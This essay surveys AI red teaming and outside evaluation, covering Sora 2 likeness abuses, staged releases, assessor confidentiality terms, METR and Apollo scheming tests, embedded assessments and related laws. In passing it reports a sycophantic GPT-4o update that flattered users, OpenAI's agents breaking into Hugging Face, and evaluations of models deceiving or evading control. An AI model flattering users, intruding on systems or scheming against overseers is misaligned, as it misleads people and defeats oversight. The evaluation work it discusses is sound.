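OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with sound, at the end of September 2025, together with a social app for sharing the results. It was obvious in advance that people's likenesses could be misused. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) names this as a concern and reports that internal red teamers and external ones from the company's Red Teaming Network tested the system. The external red teamers attacked the product's safeguards as well as the model, and their tests covered likeness.

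OpenAI launched the app with a limited number of invitations. It blocked all video uploads and restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people. The app was supposed to refuse to show real people unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo. It was also meant to refuse text requests for videos of public figures.

In OpenAI's tests, the filters caught between 95.1% and 99.7% of forbidden videos, depending on the category. But the published categories cover likeness only in combination with sexual content, so the scores don't measure how often the app would have produced a harmless-looking video of an actor who never gave permission.

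The actor Bryan Cranston told his union, SAG-AFTRA, that people had generated footage of him during Sora 2's invitation-only launch, despite the rule that performers had to opt in. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, the union said OpenAI apologised and agreed to strengthen its safeguards.

Other users made videos of dead public figures. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) described videos of Martin Luther King Jr. giving an altered version of his "I Have a Dream" speech and the children's television host Fred Rogers welcoming the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighbourhood. People sent videos of Robin Williams to his daughter Zelda, who begged them to stop. In mid-October OpenAI paused videos of King after his family complained. *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (Valinsky, 2025)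 reported that the company saw strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures but agreed that families should have control, and let estates ask it to block such videos.

The Cranston and King videos look like different kinds of failure. OpenAI had a rule against the Cranston videos, but its safeguards didn't enforce it. Its remarks about free speech suggest that it knowingly allowed at least some videos of historical figures, then found that rule unacceptable once it saw what people made. More red teaming might have caught the Cranston problem. To catch the King problem, OpenAI would have had to ask people such as King's daughter before launch, because testers who check whether the product follows its rules won't report a video that the rules permit.

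Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, noted that the new policy left unclear where OpenAI drew the line between public and historical figures, and whether every family would have to make its own request. The company later relaxed one of the launch limits. SecurityBrief UK reported that users could make videos from photos of friends and relatives if they declared that they had consent. Users can easily declare this falsely, so the safeguard depends partly on their honesty. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* also describes watermarks on shared videos and stricter checks for pictures of children.

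On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It shut the website and app on 26 April, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the API's end date. The company attributed the decision to a narrower focus and growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power and that downloads had fallen 45% by January.

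None of these explanations mentions likeness, and the timing is poor evidence that it caused the closure. OpenAI had changed its rules five months earlier, and Disney had since agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, a deal that ended with the product. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) covered the closure, which civil society groups criticised for leaving people harmed by the videos without redress.

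### Limited release as another test

OpenAI has often put a limited release between red teaming and general access, as it did with GPT-4o's voice alpha, Operator's research preview and Sora 2's invitations. The main benefit is that the company can discover a rare fault while few people are exposed to it. Suppose an update causes serious harm to one user in 100,000. If a company with 500 million users gave the update to 1% of them, it would harm about 50 people, which might be enough for the company to notice. Releasing it to everyone at once would harm about 5,000.

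The objection is that those 50 people are real, and most never agreed to look for faults. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues needed approval from ethics boards and informed consent from participants before asking them to talk to a chatbot for a month. Kirk and colleagues also monitored participants' welfare throughout. The post-mortem on sycophancy doesn't describe comparable protections for the users in the A/B test, although they received an experimental version of a product that some people rely on for very personal advice.

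A limited release exposes fewer people to an unknown risk than a full release, which is usually the alternative. This is a good reason to start small, but it doesn't excuse skipping a test that could have found the fault without users. For example, some OpenAI staff had already sensed the sycophancy problem, and the company could have asked them to investigate before it gave the model to anyone else.

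The optional alpha phase that OpenAI proposed after the episode would at least let people choose whether to take part. Volunteers would probably be heavier users than average, so they would be a poor guide to how common a problem is, but they could help reveal emotional reliance. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, heavy users of AI had about 11 times the odds of having sought companionship or emotional support from it.

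A limited release also has to last long enough, and the developer has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 included real users, but the company drew the wrong conclusion because it was measuring whether they liked the model. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that even a good measure of attachment might show little in the first few days. To detect such effects, a developer would need to limit the new version to a small group for weeks while competitors release theirs.

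It is also easier to justify when the company can reverse the harm. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, though it couldn't take back any advice people had already followed. A fake video is harder to recall because users can copy it to other sites. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, complained that infringing Sora videos had spread on OpenAI's service and across social media.

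Invitations limited how many people could make Sora videos, but the videos could still depict people who hadn't been invited. Cranston didn't need an account to appear in one, and neither he nor the King family could opt out of a test they hadn't joined. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material. For a product like this, consent from invited users covers only some of the people at risk, and the rest depend on the filters working from the first day.

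## Who controls access, and what outside testers may report

OpenAI usually has its red teamers sign non-disclosure agreements, so a tester who made a fake video of Martin Luther King Jr. with Sora 2 before launch would probably have needed the company's permission to mention it. After launch, anyone who saw such a video could complain about it publicly.

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside organisations that assess models before release. These assessors can use their results for noncommercial research, but OpenAI must first approve any publication in writing. Under the contracts, confidential information includes everything a non-public model produces, the assessor's work with that model, and the contract's terms. The terms for individual red teamers may differ.

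A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released that version by the time the assessor wants to publish. This matters for staged testing because developers never release most checkpoints. Suppose a phase 2 tester working under these terms recorded GPT-4o imitating a user's voice in April 2024. If the April checkpoint never became public, the recording would stay confidential even after the voice feature launched. The tester could try to reproduce the fault in the public app and publish that result, but would fail if OpenAI had already fixed it. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

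OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check their accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. It may seldom use its power to refuse, but when a tester publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the tester found no faults or couldn't get approval to describe them.

### Selection, pay and time

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. But a tester who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if they turn down the money. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it an incentive to keep relations cordial, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an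 AI model is safe* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest because it both evaluates Anthropic's models and promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release, but got four. It had already reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

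Tight deadlines favour automated tests. In four days, a team can do useful work with a prepared set of biology questions, but it can't learn whether people grow attached to a voice. The GPT-4o red teamers had more time because their campaign lasted almost four months, though OpenAI doesn't report how many hours any of them worked.

The developer also chooses which version of the model outside testers receive. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are ready for public release or intended for it. If it thinks a question requires more, it may provide a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors of its reasoning model o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

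An assessor can't safely apply results from one version of a model to another. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR's former parent organisation, assessed GPT-4 in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning that ARC would need to test the launch version and train it further itself before anyone could reliably judge that version's dangerous abilities.

### METR and Apollo Research on GPT-4o

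The GPT-4o red teamers worked within a campaign that OpenAI designed. METR and Apollo Research, which are separate organisations, assessed the same model using their own methods.

In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its GPT-4o work as a partnership with the developer and dates it to 7 August 2024. That was twelve weeks after the text release and the day before OpenAI published the system card. METR measured how well the model could carry out long computer tasks by itself.

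Apollo tested GPT-4o for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which means secretly working against its developers' intentions. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo used 14 tasks to test how well the model could reason about itself and about what others believe. GPT-4o did well when it only had to answer questions about other people's beliefs, but worse when it had to apply this kind of reasoning while acting as an agent. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

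Neither assessment covered voice, so the most independent evidence about GPT-4o concerns autonomy and scheming. Nearly everything the card reports about cloned voices, accents and interruptions comes from OpenAI's own tests and from people it selected. The two organisations' results came too late to delay the text version, but a very alarming result could still have delayed the wider voice release.

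Another advantage of separate organisations is that they can publicly decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a note that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment. An individual red teamer who thought the GPT-4o testing was inadequate had no comparable place to say so. The system card acknowledges 97 people by name, but readers can't tell whether any of them agreed with its conclusions.

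The word "partnership" also overstates how secure METR's position was. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal and says METR did not yet have formal commitments to access. A developer with no obligation to provide access can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

### Testing as reassurance

Critics argue that companies can get the reputational benefit of red teaming without learning much from it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, report that the field has no agreement on what an exercise should cover, how to organise it or how to judge the results. A figure in a system card such as "more than 100 external red teamers" is therefore hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether each person spent an afternoon or a month with the model.

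They also think that most AI red teaming starts too late. In the military tradition that gave the practice its name, a red team challenges a plan before anyone carries it out. For a voice assistant, this would mean asking at the start whether it should sound affectionate at all. The GPT-4o testers' assignment did not include questioning the product's basic design.

Majumdar and colleagues propose telling useful red teaming from red teaming done for show by looking at how the developer follows up. The developer should track each problem, decide how serious it is, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused new ones. By this standard, the GPT-4o campaign's record is mixed. OpenAI published before-and-after scores for speaker identification and famous quotations, but neither a fix nor a score for the model's non-native accents. The campaign wasn't purely for show, but outsiders can confirm the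 follow-up for only a few of the problems.

Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, asks who decides what counts as evidence, and whether exercises like OpenAI's public red-teaming contest examine risk or mainly satisfy outside demands for accountability. The contest offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in two of OpenAI's open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download. It was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. An entrant who showed that an old fault was still there might have won nothing, even if that fault mattered more to users than a clever new attack.

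AEF-1 partly addresses the lack of standards. It includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest, and SecureBio's public answers show that it had four days for its evaluation. The standard can't make a company allow 20 days, but it lets readers discount a result that an evaluator produced in a hurry.

### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. Competitors can learn what is coming from a report on an unreleased model, and anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic argues that some of its safety information would be useful to malicious people or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

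Delaying publication can also protect users. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. CAISI would have put users at risk if it had published its attack on ChatGPT agent before OpenAI repaired the product.

This argument supports a delay, and it does so much more strongly for the details of an attack than for the fact that it exists. Once the flaw is fixed, a criminal can do little with a statement such as "We found a serious flaw, and the company took three weeks to fix it."

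Commercial secrets are harder to deal with. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past negotiations, who said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a company could easily regard the way it combines reward signals as a trade secret. But an outside report on the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 that omitted this information could describe the flattery without explaining it.

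Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators also need to protect their test questions, because a test loses its value if the developer can prepare for it. OpenAI sometimes agrees not to keep the data from an outside evaluation, but it kept and reused the conversations from GPT-4o red teaming. Reusing them helps improve the model, but nobody can later use the same conversations as an independent check.

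The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because a company's own staff know its systems best. This is plausible, since the GPT-4o testers could report that the model's voice had changed, but only OpenAI's engineers could inspect the training that made this possible.

### Assessors inside the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and pressure for outside scrutiny grew. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had equipment, office space and access to its internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements covering Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce.

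The terms vary a great deal:

| Assessor | Length | What it can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not reported | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its own findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Findings that Anthropic approves |
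| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | One report; OpenAI may request redactions, and internal-only models are off limits |

OpenAI also gave METR access to checkpoints and records from its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

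Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's employees use, which is a serious restriction because it keeps the public from learning about faults in those models. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

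Transluce can also report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo publishes no finding on a question because it wasn't allowed to investigate, it can say so.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Employees may still be careful about what they tell an assessor, since OpenAI has to approve most of these contacts in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages,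 according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they investigated. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the objection. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

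By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing how much access Apollo had been given. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. Without such an example, outsiders can't judge who is right. Both accounts could be accurate if Apollo's access was limited to that one training run.

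None of the four published scopes at OpenAI mentions a voice, image or video product. OpenAI says the first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which come before a consumer app. The models may well be multimodal, but the assessors are examining deception, manipulation and evasion of control. METR's remit at Anthropic is broader, since it can publish on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and the reported terms don't exclude consumer products. Its reported purpose, though, is to assess risks from the models and how the company manages them.

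### What the law requires

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and that only a legal mandate would change this. NPR added that no law requires outside evaluations. None was in effect at the time, but Illinois had already passed SB 315. Signed in July 2026, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

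California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A promise of outside testing may therefore become enforceable if a company includes it in its framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to leave it out.

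Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Open-ended red teaming is meant to look for such risks.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't directly require outside evaluators either, but companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any. The commitment applies to the model and to dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer could meet it in full without letting any outsider try an unreleased voice app.
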